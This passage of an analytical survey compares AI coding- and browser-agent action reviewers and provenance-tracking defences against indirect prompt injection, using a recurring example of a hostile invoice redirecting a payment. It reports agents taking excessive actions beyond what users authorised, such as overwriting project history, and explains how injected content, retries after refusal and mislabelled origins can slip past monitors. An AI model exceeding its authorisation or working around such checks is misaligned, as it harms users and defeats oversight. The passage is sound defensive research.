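The rules for such approvals are fairly strict. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. In Codex, the user can approve a single retry of the exact action that Auto-review refused, but OpenAI says the retry still goes through Auto-review, which can refuse it again. Both resemble the approvals in Dongol's proofs that cover exact arguments, although in Claude Code and Codex a model interprets the approval.

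Limits the user states in conversation are less dependable. If a user tells Claude Code not to deploy anything yet, the classifier should enforce that until the user lifts it. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, and the limit can disappear when Claude Code summarises a long session. For anything that must hold, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, which is effectively enforced by a runtime monitor.

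### Influence through the action

Parker's statement that the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web" is accurate if the metadata contains no page text. But Parker also calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" to injection because it reads web pages. A hostile page can therefore still affect the critic indirectly, by influencing the action the critic judges.

If a page led the agent to choose the plumber's old saved account, for example, the critic would receive an accurate description of an ordinary payment. Berschadski's later claim that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if someone tries to hijack the agent with an injection is too strong, because the critic can veto such an action only if it looks wrong.

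Chrome has other protections for this reason. It limits which sites the agent can act on, although the first version enforced only part of the planned restriction. A classifier checks each page for injections. The agent is also supposed to ask the user's permission before making a payment or purchase or sending a message, or have the user complete the step. If the agent asked the user to confirm the plumber's payment, the user could spot the wrong account, but only if they knew the right one.

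Anthropic added its separate injection scan because of this indirect route. The scan examines each tool output before the agent reads it. If something looks like an injection, the scan adds a warning that the agent should be suspicious and return to what the user asked for. Anthropic argues that the two layers reinforce each other, since an attack has to get past the scan and then produce an action that the classifier rates as safe and in line with the request.

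This probably makes attacks harder, but the two miss rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. An ordinary invoice with a changed account number may get past both the scan and the classifier for the same reason, because nothing about it looks unusual.

### Refusals and retries

When the reviewer refuses an action, all three products tell the agent so that it can try something else. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in internal use at OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. But an agent under an attacker's influence also gets another try. For this reason, SPA, the plan-first system from Girrens and Wang, sends nothing back to its planner.

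The makers therefore limit retries. Chrome's planner can return control to the user after repeated failures. Claude Code starts prompting the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

Even three tries can matter. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions, and the agent proposes up to three different ones. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be

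1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

This is only an illustration. Both coding agents are instructed not to work around a refusal, and a reviewer that refuses one harmful action will probably refuse a similar one.

Anthropic has changed two details since March. In most sessions, the refusal now gives the rule the action broke instead of explaining the decision, which probably leaves a hijacked agent with less information to exploit. In runs with no user present, Claude Code used to stop when it reached the limit. Anthropic now says it refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

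### Checks when agents pass on work

Claude Code's agent can delegate part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent asked for looks authorised to a reviewer that relies on the user's messages. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison.

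Claude Code checks again when the subagent finishes, because the subagent may have read an injection while working. In the March version, the classifier reviewed the subagent's actions. If it found something suspicious, Claude Code added a warning to the results but still delivered them.

According to the November documentation, the classifier also reviews the subagent's final report, not just its work. It can therefore catch instructions in the report that wouldn't appear in a list of actions. But the report is written by an agent that may have read hostile text, and Anthropic keeps such an agent's prose out of its ordinary reviews. If the report misleads the classifier, the main agent doesn't get a warning. The main agent's later actions still go through the usual checks, so the mistake doesn't by itself authorise anything.

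Claude Code also checks messages that one agent sends to another while both are working. Neither company has published miss rates for these hand-off checks, but the experiments on files passed between agents suggest they would be worth measuring.

### Published error rates

Both coding companies tested their reviewers on real and synthetic actions.

| Reviewer | Actions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
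| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Real requests inside OpenAI to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% caught |
| Auto-review | Synthetic injections in three categories | 99.3% caught |
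| Auto-review | Synthetic injections in all categories | 90.2% caught |

Auto mode reviews actions in two stages. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and the same model then reasons about the actions it flagged. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the data leaks, but it blocked 8.5% of real actions. The reasoning stage removed most of those false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through.

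The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Hu's reviewers made a similar mistake when they accepted weak evidence of authorisation, although the misleading signals in Anthropic's cases didn't come from an attacker.

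None of auto mode's three tests measures how often it approves an action that an injection caused. The test on data leaks comes closest, since attackers often try to steal data, but Anthropic generated those leaks without an injected agent having to choose them. They may therefore look more or less suspicious than leaks caused by a real injection.

OpenAI tested its reviewer on injections, and it caught 99.3% of attacks that involved running an outsider's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Including the remaining categories, such as deleting or tampering with data, lowers the figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They may well be right, but the result then depends on which attacks count as harmful. They don't give the number of cases.

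These figures can't be used to rank the two products fairly, because they cover different actions and the approval rate depends on which actions are counted. Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, but its effective approval rate is 99.93% if actions that never needed review count as approvals.

Google has published no miss rate for Chrome's critic. Parker describes automated attacks that Google uses to check whether changes make Chrome safer, but doesn't give the results, and neither does Berschadski's update.

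Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, later tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the first round, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo shared and a set it withheld. Anthropic reports that, on the withheld set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

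This is better evidence about the reviewer than most published results, because Apollo supplied the harmful actions instead of waiting for an agent to propose them. It also suggests that a reviewer can improve without reading the agent's explanations, if ordinary software gives it relevant facts.

### The commissioned comparison with Codex

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex in a study that Anthropic had commissioned. It used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The models were Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

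| Agent | Attack success without a reviewer | Attack success with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presents the zero as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of injection. But if each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% success rate without auto mode amounts to two successes in 2,160. Even a reviewer that approved everything would have scored close to zero, and the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. A larger difference still wouldn't have shown how much the reviewer contributed, because auto mode also includes the injection scan.

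The Codex result is more informative. Its percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks without Auto-review and 42 with it, a reduction of about 69%. If Auto-review had checked a request from each of the 137 attacks, it would have approved about 31% of them, far above the 0.7% miss rate in OpenAI's own test of three categories. But some of the attacks may never have triggered a review, and the sandbox may have stopped others.

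Some features of the test could also have affected the comparison between companies. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models or reviewers it tested. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the same simple browser tools and left out the protections in each company's browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at the "high" setting. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

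Willison responded that Anthropic was "making big claims". The models almost never obeyed these particular attacks, even without a reviewer. The result therefore supports a claim about the models, but it doesn't show what Claude Code's classifier would do if a better attack changed the agent's action.

### Comparison with human approval

Anthropic also compared auto mode with the people it replaces. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked for permission before acting. During each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

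The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both. The testers also became less careful, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is fairly strong evidence that people who approve dozens of routine requests provide little protection, but weaker evidence about people working on their own code, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The company also inserted the dangerous command regardless of what the agent had been doing. An agent influenced by an injection might propose something that fits the task much better, like a payment to the wrong account when the user has asked it to pay a bill. The experiment doesn't show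 how well people or auto mode would catch that.

Anthropic reports a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their projects could explain some of the gap.

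### Tests on ambiguous permissions

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this without an attacker, using 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and clean up files and code branches. The user's aim was clear, but the request didn't fully specify which items the agent could touch.

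The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checked. But among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier also missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues note that their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous requests. Their figure measures the whole product's coverage on those requests, including actions that skip the classifier. It isn't the share of injections that get through.

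In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with a third coding agent, Qwen Code, on the same 128 requests. Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions.

| Reviewer | Excessive actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

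No reviewer blocked excessive actions significantly more often than acceptable ones. The results also varied between runs. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 actions in one run, then 10 and 16 of the same 24 in two others.

These rates make the reviewers look worse than they are, since 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. For example, the benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the current user's files, but the user didn't specify whose files to delete. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. The reviewers also blocked fewer acceptable actions.

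Stronger reviewing models didn't solve the problem. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more capable models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intent. But with the original requests, a stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of the 84 excessive Codex actions, while the usual one missed 77. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one of Claude Code's 24, but it did this by refusing to answer whenever it had to give a judgment in the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

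Some of Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Auto-review rates both the user's authorisation and the risk, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that it can approve low-risk actions automatically. In one run with the rules stated, Auto-review rated 30 excessive actions low for authorisation, meaning the user hadn't clearly authorised them, and medium for risk. It still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible.

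Yang and colleagues also ran each agent on 244 AgentDojo cases that contained injections. None of the agents proposed an action that the benchmark counted as excessive, so the reviewers again had none to block. They blocked some legitimate work, with false alarm rates of about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code.

The study helps measure what a reviewer loses when it can't read tool outputs. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same reviewing procedure, based on Qwen Code's. With the original requests, adding tool outputs didn't reduce misses overall. When the requests stated the rules, adding tool outputs reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%, and from 60% to 4% for job cancellations. These outputs contained no injected text,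 so the results don't show how often an attacker could use them to mislead the reviewer.

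## What provenance tracking adds and costs

A reviewer that reads tool outputs can check where an account number came from, but it also reads any text an attacker put there. Withholding the outputs keeps that text from the reviewer but also prevents it from tracing the number, a loss Anthropic accepts for Claude Code's classifier. Provenance tracking is a possible compromise, in which software gives the reviewer each value's origin without the surrounding text.

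### What the plan leaves out

Take two runs in which the assistant proposes to pay 480 pounds to the same account. In one, the number came from the user's address book, and in the other it came from the email. The request u and the plan p are identical, so a reviewer that receives nothing else must approve both with the same probability. An origin record r gives it a third input:

d = Reviewer(u, p, r)

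For the invoice, r might look like this.

| Part of the plan | Origin |
|---|---|
| Decision to pay now | Agent, after reading an outside email |
| Account number | Outside email |
| Amount | Outside email |
| "The account details are current" | Agent, after reading an outside email, with no lookup |

The last row would be especially useful to the reviewer because it shows that the assistant never made the check its note implies. The reviewer could also see from the first row that the email might have influenced a choice between the plumber's two saved accounts.

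The provenance record would look the same for a genuine invoice and an altered one. It only helps the reviewer see that the account number needs confirmation from outside the email.

The provenance record also has to exclude text written by outsiders. If it included an email's subject line, the sender could use it to write to the reviewer. A label chosen from a fixed list of eight source types carries at most 3 bits, and an outsider shouldn't be able to make an email count as "user".

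A prose note could contain the same information, but any model that handles the note may rewrite it. In Hu's experiments, models compressing notes often lost the "unverified" tag, and restoring it only partly helped. Software can record a value's origin when the value arrives and store that record where no model can edit it.

Records kept by software can still be wrong. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines a monitor that trusts a payee if the payee appeared earlier in a structured field of the agent's history. Outsiders can write part of that history, so planted text could make a stranger look like a known payee without deceiving any model. The fix that worked was to count a tool result only if it answers a lookup the agent made. Louck links log entries so that later edits are detectable, but this doesn't correct a label that was wrong from the start. Few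 of the systems covered by *From Agent Traces to Trust* have any reported protection against tampering.

### Labels on the context and on single values

The method that takes the least compute is to give the whole context one combined label, as the basic planner in FIDES does. This needs no extra model calls and can't miss influence from anything it has labelled correctly. But every plan the agent makes after opening its first email gets the label U. With its checks on, the basic planner completed 41.9% of AgentDojo tasks, half as many as it completed with them off.

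Labels on single values are more informative. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, which gives each value a set of sources O, a trust level τ and a set of unmet conditions B. When the agent's software combines two values, it merges their tags:

(O₁, τ₁, B₁) + (O₂, τ₂, B₂) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂)

PACT would therefore list both the email and the tax rate as sources for an invoice total with tax added. It then checks each argument against a rule for its role, much as FIDES can. An exception can raise trust in a value only for a particular role, so accepting an account number for one purpose doesn't make it trusted for others.

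Costa and colleagues also suggest labeling data with a list of everyone who could have written it, which would suit a reviewer. Combining two values joins their lists. The label "user or plumber" is more useful than U, since a reviewer might accept the plumber's influence on the amount but not on a change of bank account.

This tracking works as long as software moves the values. If the agent reads the email and types the number itself, the software can record only that a model produced the digits. Xu and Meng (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, explain that ordinary program analysis can't trace values through a model call, because it needs a summary of how each function's inputs affect its outputs and a model call has none. FIDES avoids the problem by hiding values from the planner, which restricts what the planner can do. Otherwise, the system has to assume that everything in the context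 affected the output or try to find out what did.

### Rerunning with less context

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, it identifies the influential messages and then generates the answer again from those messages alone. Write C for the full context and S for the selected part:

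output = Model(S)

label(output) = the combined label of the messages in S

In the example of the assistant that read a newsletter before paying the plumber's saved account, the method drops the newsletter if it judges that the newsletter had no effect, then generates the payment again and labels it T. This is much safer than removing the newsletter's label from the original answer. The model doesn't see the newsletter on the second run, so the newsletter's text can't directly affect the new answer, even if the method misjudged its influence on the first.

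An implicit flow is still possible, because something has to choose S. If that choice depends on an answer the model gave with the newsletter in its context, the newsletter may affect which messages survive, and the combined label of S wouldn't reflect this.

Siddiqui and colleagues built two versions of their method. One puts the selected material into the prompt, and the other uses a language model that adjusts its predictions by looking up similar stored text. They compared both with asking a model to predict the right label. In their agent test, the new method gave a more permissive label in more than 85% of cases. Costa and colleagues report that the regenerated answers are about as useful as the originals, although FIDES doesn't use the method.

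The 85% figure measures how much over-tainting the method avoids, not how often its labels are correct. The method also needs extra computation to find S and generate the answer again. It doesn't help much with the plumber's invoice. The assistant needs the email to know how much to pay, so the payment correctly keeps the label U.

### Inferring influence

NeuroTaint, the auditing tool from Cai and colleagues, labels the agent's original actions without regenerating them. To assign labels, it uses text matching and then a model's counterfactual judgement. It also stores labels with anything the agent saves, so it can connect Monday's invoice to Tuesday's payment.

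| Result on 400 test cases | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Real influence found | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |

NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases in which outside text changed the agent's decision without appearing in the action, which is impressive for a method that mostly reads logs. FIDES missed 92 influences, but 40 of them came from four agent frameworks in which it raised no alarms. Its labels may not have been properly connected to the tools there, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. The 106 false alarms are more informative because they show how often an agent can read something and then act without using it.

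NeuroTaint raised most of its false alarms when the action and the outside text shared a topic. The test set contains 14 such cases in which the text had no influence, and NeuroTaint flagged all 14. It flagged only two of the other 186 cases without influence. This pattern is worrying for an assistant that handles invoices, where a shared topic is normal. If the user typed in the account number and an email discussed the same bill, NeuroTaint might well attribute the payment to the email.

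The audit adds about 0.25 seconds per unit of agent activity, and each question to the model uses 457 tokens on average. This overhead is small, but NeuroTaint works on completed runs, so as tested it would detect the email's influence only after the money had been sent.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) presents a guardrail that runs before each action. It uses a model to judge whether the tool is relevant to the current subtask and which arguments need a traceable source. In a later step, a model checks the agent's interpretation without seeing the proposed action, so the action should be less likely to bias the check. But the subtask comes from the agent, which may already have read a hostile email. An attacker's account number can also be traced to the attacker's invoice, so having a traceable source doesn't make it legitimate.

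### A reviewer given the inferred flow

Cai and colleagues also tested reviewers on NeuroTaint's results, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an informed reviewer. NeuroTaint passed them 203 suspected flows, of which 187 were real. The reviewers had to assume the influence was real and decide only whether to block the action.

| Reviewer | Real flows blocked | False alarms blocked |
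|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 126 of 187 | 0 of 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 169 of 187 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 of 187 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 of 187 | 0 of 16 |

The combined system caught 63% of all real flows with the weakest reviewer and 89.5% with the strongest, counting the 13 flows NeuroTaint missed in the total. The reviewers also rejected nearly all of NeuroTaint's false alarms, so the combined system was more precise than NeuroTaint alone.

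The reviewers received the outside text along with NeuroTaint's findings, so they didn't have a clean context. Cai and colleagues also didn't test them on the same cases without the findings, so the origin information may have contributed a lot or very little. The scoring also treats every real flow as something to block, but a reviewer should approve some real flows, such as a payment that takes its amount from an honest invoice.

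### Permissions that come only from the user

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines an origin record with permissions that untrusted text can't change. Before each tool call, PACE freezes the arguments and compares them with earlier values. A match links the argument to the earlier value's source, and these links form a graph. PACE then looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect and finds the least disruptive way to cut it. Because PACE can't change past calls, it usually blocks the new one.

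A separate check determines whether the user authorised the effect, regardless of those paths. PACE derives permissions only from the user's authenticated request and sets limits such as purpose, arguments, budget and expiry. Nothing the agent reads or writes later can extend these permissions.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models. In 79 comparisons with other defences, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo's most effective group of attacks, the rate fell from 48–100% to 0–8%, depending on the model. The share of tasks completed fell by no more than three percentage points on any full benchmark.

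A further experiment on a subset of cases, with the model Qwen-3.8-27B, separates the two checks.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attacks → tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks → tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% → 76.8% | 25.0% → 66.7% |
| Origin paths only | 0% → 13.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Permissions only | 0% → 64.6% | 1.7% → 36.7% |
| Full system | 0% → 67.2% | 0% → 33.3% |

These results are some of the best evidence that tracing untrusted influence isn't enough to decide what to allow. The path check alone stopped every attack in the table, but it did so by blocking nearly all the work. In AgentDyn, PACE found a path to cut in 88% of the calls it examined, and a warning on that many calls would barely help a reviewer pick out the bad ones. The permission check alone did nearly as well as the full system, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination has no demonstrated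 security benefit of its own.

The three-point figure also needs qualifying because the number of completed AgentDyn tasks fell by half. Both results can be right, since the subset has a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark, but a user whose work resembles the subset would lose much more than three points.

Li and colleagues prove that a stricter version of PACE keeps the paths represented in its graph cut, but they tested a more lenient version that can restore a blocked call if the permission check accepts it. Neither version guarantees noninterference. The matching misses values that a model has paraphrased or translated, and the graph can't include effects that a tool doesn't declare. In a small adaptive test, 21 of 30 attacks beat the undefended agent and none beat PACE, though the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%.

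"Pay the plumber's invoice" would be a hard request for PACE because the user authorises a payment without naming an account. Someone has to decide whether that permission covers any account the invoice lists. If it does, the attacker's account qualifies; otherwise, the assistant has to ask the user.

### Whether models use the origin they receive

An origin record helps a reviewer only if the reviewer acts on it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested a related skill by giving models five web pages that repeated a claim about something fictional. In 100 scenarios, every page ultimately relied on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess, and a model failed if it presented the claim as established. In 96 matched scenarios, independent records supported the claim, so a model couldn't do well just by doubting everything.

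Seven of the twelve models failed in 29% to 96% of the weak-source scenarios. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed in 5% or fewer and still accepted most of the well-supported claims.

Jiao and colleagues then gave three models increasingly explicit information about the sources in 30 of the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini did worst in the main test.

| Information given to GPT-4o-mini | Weak claims presented as established |
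|---|---|
| Graph of which page cites which | 22 of 30 |
| List of original sources | 6 of 30 |
| Its own diagnosis in a structured record | 4 of 30 |
| Explicit source type | 0 of 30 |

All three models scored zero once they were given the source type. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4.1-mini needed only an instruction to trace the sources and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely failed even without help.

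In another test, few models used a citation graph unprompted. Jiao and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios in identical neutral language, changing only two citations so that the pages had either one origin or two. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 scenarios with one origin and 93 of 100 with two. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Opus 4.8. The other nine models barely distinguished the two, and GPT-4o called the claim established in all 200 scenarios. So a reviewer should probably receive a label such as "account number: outside email" rather than a diagram of every step the agent took.

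### Passing on the judgement

Jiao and colleagues also tested what happens when one step reads the pages and the next receives only a summary. GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of the 100 weak claims when asked directly. When it then answered from its own summary, it presented 76 of them as established. Adding its earlier verdict as a separate field reduced the number to 3.

With verdicts from Opus 4.8, four cheaper models made no mistakes on 400 weak claims and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. Putting the verdict in a fixed English sentence worked as well as putting it in a structured field. Both apparently worked because the summarising model couldn't reword the verdict, so a record for a reviewer can be in plain English as long as software writes it.

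The models followed wrong labels almost as closely as correct ones. When a deliberately weak model wrongly marked claims as independently supported, the answering models presented 159 of 164 as established. A reviewer that relied on labels this heavily would be only as reliable as the system that assigns them.

Hu's reviewers followed labels less reliably than Jiao and colleagues' models, and some approved most of the risky actions despite the "unverified" tag. But Jiao and colleagues gave their models an explicit policy on what each kind of source could justify. Their models also answered questions rather than approving payments, and no attacker was involved. Their results make it plausible that a clear label would help a reviewer, but don't show by how much.

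### When a trusted tool repeats an untrusted claim

An origin record has to survive rewriting. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this with a memory system that weighs each claim by a reliability score r:

r = min(rank of the source, confidence of the wording)

Taking the minimum prevents confident wording from raising a claim above its source's rank. This matters because a false claim in an authoritative style scored 0.96 for its wording, compared with 0.25 for a hedged one.

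Singh gave the memory four trusted statements of a fact and then up to 50 false ones from a source with a rank of 0.2. The false claims never won. Three simpler memory systems all eventually accepted the falsehood every time. The arithmetic is easy to follow if there are only two possible values. Each false statement multiplies the odds in favour of the false value by

r / (1 − r)

At a rank of 0.2, each repetition multiplies the claim's odds by one quarter, making the claim less likely to be accepted. At 0.6, each repetition multiplies the odds by 1.5, so enough repetitions will get the claim accepted. This is consistent with Singh's finding that the defence worked for ranks up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

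Singh then had the same false claims arrive through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. The attack success rate returned to 100% when the claims took on the tool's rank, but fell to 0% when they kept their original rank. In the invoice example, the first method would label the account number "accounting software", while the second would label it "outside email, read by the accounting software".

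The experiment supports carrying a claim's original rank through the tool, but Singh didn't build the tracking to do it. The ranks came from an oracle that always had the correct source, and the tests were synthetic. A real tracker would have to follow the claim through the tool, which it may not be able to access.

Louck has a workable but blunt rule for tools whose internals software can't inspect. A tool's output takes the lowest trust level of anything the agent passed in, and it counts as trusted only if the tool is also on an approved list. In Louck's tests with eight models, disguising a memory's origin defeated existing defences up to 68% of the time but never defeated this one, which also kept all the legitimate actions working. This lack of successful attacks is expected, because the rule ignores wording and the test assumes correct labels at the start. If an approved tool fetches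 hostile data on its own, its output would still count as trusted.

Low ranks also suppress true information. When Singh's memory system received true corrections from sources ranked 0.3, its average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the noisiest setting. This is partly because the formula multiplies the odds of the corrected value by about 0.43 at that rank, so a correction counts as evidence against the value it reports. If the plumber really has changed banks and says so by email, a system like this would rate the old account as more likely to be correct than before.

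### Origin is not truth

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) found the same trade-off in a memory system that ranks stored text by its similarity to a question and the trustworthiness of its source. The study added 360 false statements to the memory, about 1.2% of its contents. The statements contained no instructions, and a content filter that caught 83% of indirect injections in another test stopped none of them.

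Let s be the weight on similarity and w the weight on trust, with a fixed gap of 0.7 between the trust scores of ordinary and untrusted sources. An untrusted statement ranks above an ordinary one if its lead in similarity exceeds

0.7 × w / s

| Trust weighting | Lead needed | Correct answers with false statements present | Correct answers when the true evidence is untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 36 of 120 | 103 of 120 |
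| Weak | 0.175 | 38 of 120 | Not tested |
| Strong | 0.544 | 57 of 120 | 5 of 120 |

The false statements had a lead of 0.32, so the weak setting made almost no difference. The strong setting helped against the attack but excluded almost all untrusted text. The last column had no false statements, but the system still lost nearly every answer because the true evidence had arrived through an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of the results that untrusted text can occupy, so that it can't crowd out everything else or vanish, but hasn't built this.

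A reviewer that counts an outside origin against a payment faces a similar choice. If the origin counts for little, a plausible invoice will outweigh it, and if it counts for a lot, the reviewer will refuse every invoice. In a related result about add-on tools, Li and colleagues prove that a check must treat a safe tool and a leaking one alike if it has the same evidence about both. An honest invoice and a fraudulent one can have the same origin record, in which case even a skilled reviewer needs a second source, such as the address book or a call to the plumber, to tell them apart.

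### Informing a reviewer and enforcing a rule

Most of these systems, including PACT, FIDES and Louck's design, use the origin in a fixed rule instead of showing it to a reviewer. Such a rule might refuse any unconfirmed payment whose recipient came from an untrusted source. The rule gives the same result every time, and no explanation can change it. But it also refuses legitimate invoices, much as SPA's label checks blocked a good deal of ordinary work.

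A reviewer with the same record could be more flexible, for example by approving a new account for a 20-pound bill but requiring confirmation for a 480-pound one. But it could also ignore the record, trust a wrong label or accept the agent's assurance that the details are current. None of these studies tests a reviewer with a clean context on the same injected plans with and without an origin record, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

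The effect on security also depends on how a system combines the two. If a payment needs approval from both the rule and the reviewer, adding the reviewer can only reduce the number of bad payments that a given set of proposals produces:

allowed = rule accepts AND reviewer accepts

If the reviewer can overrule a refusal, adding it can only increase that number:

allowed = rule accepts OR reviewer accepts

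PlanGuard uses its verifier in the second way, to allow legitimate actions that the rule blocked. For the plumber's invoice, the rule would block the payment because the account number came from an email, and the reviewer would then decide whether to pay anyway. The origin record flags the right case for review, but the payment's safety then depends on how well the reviewer judges an account number that an outsider supplied.
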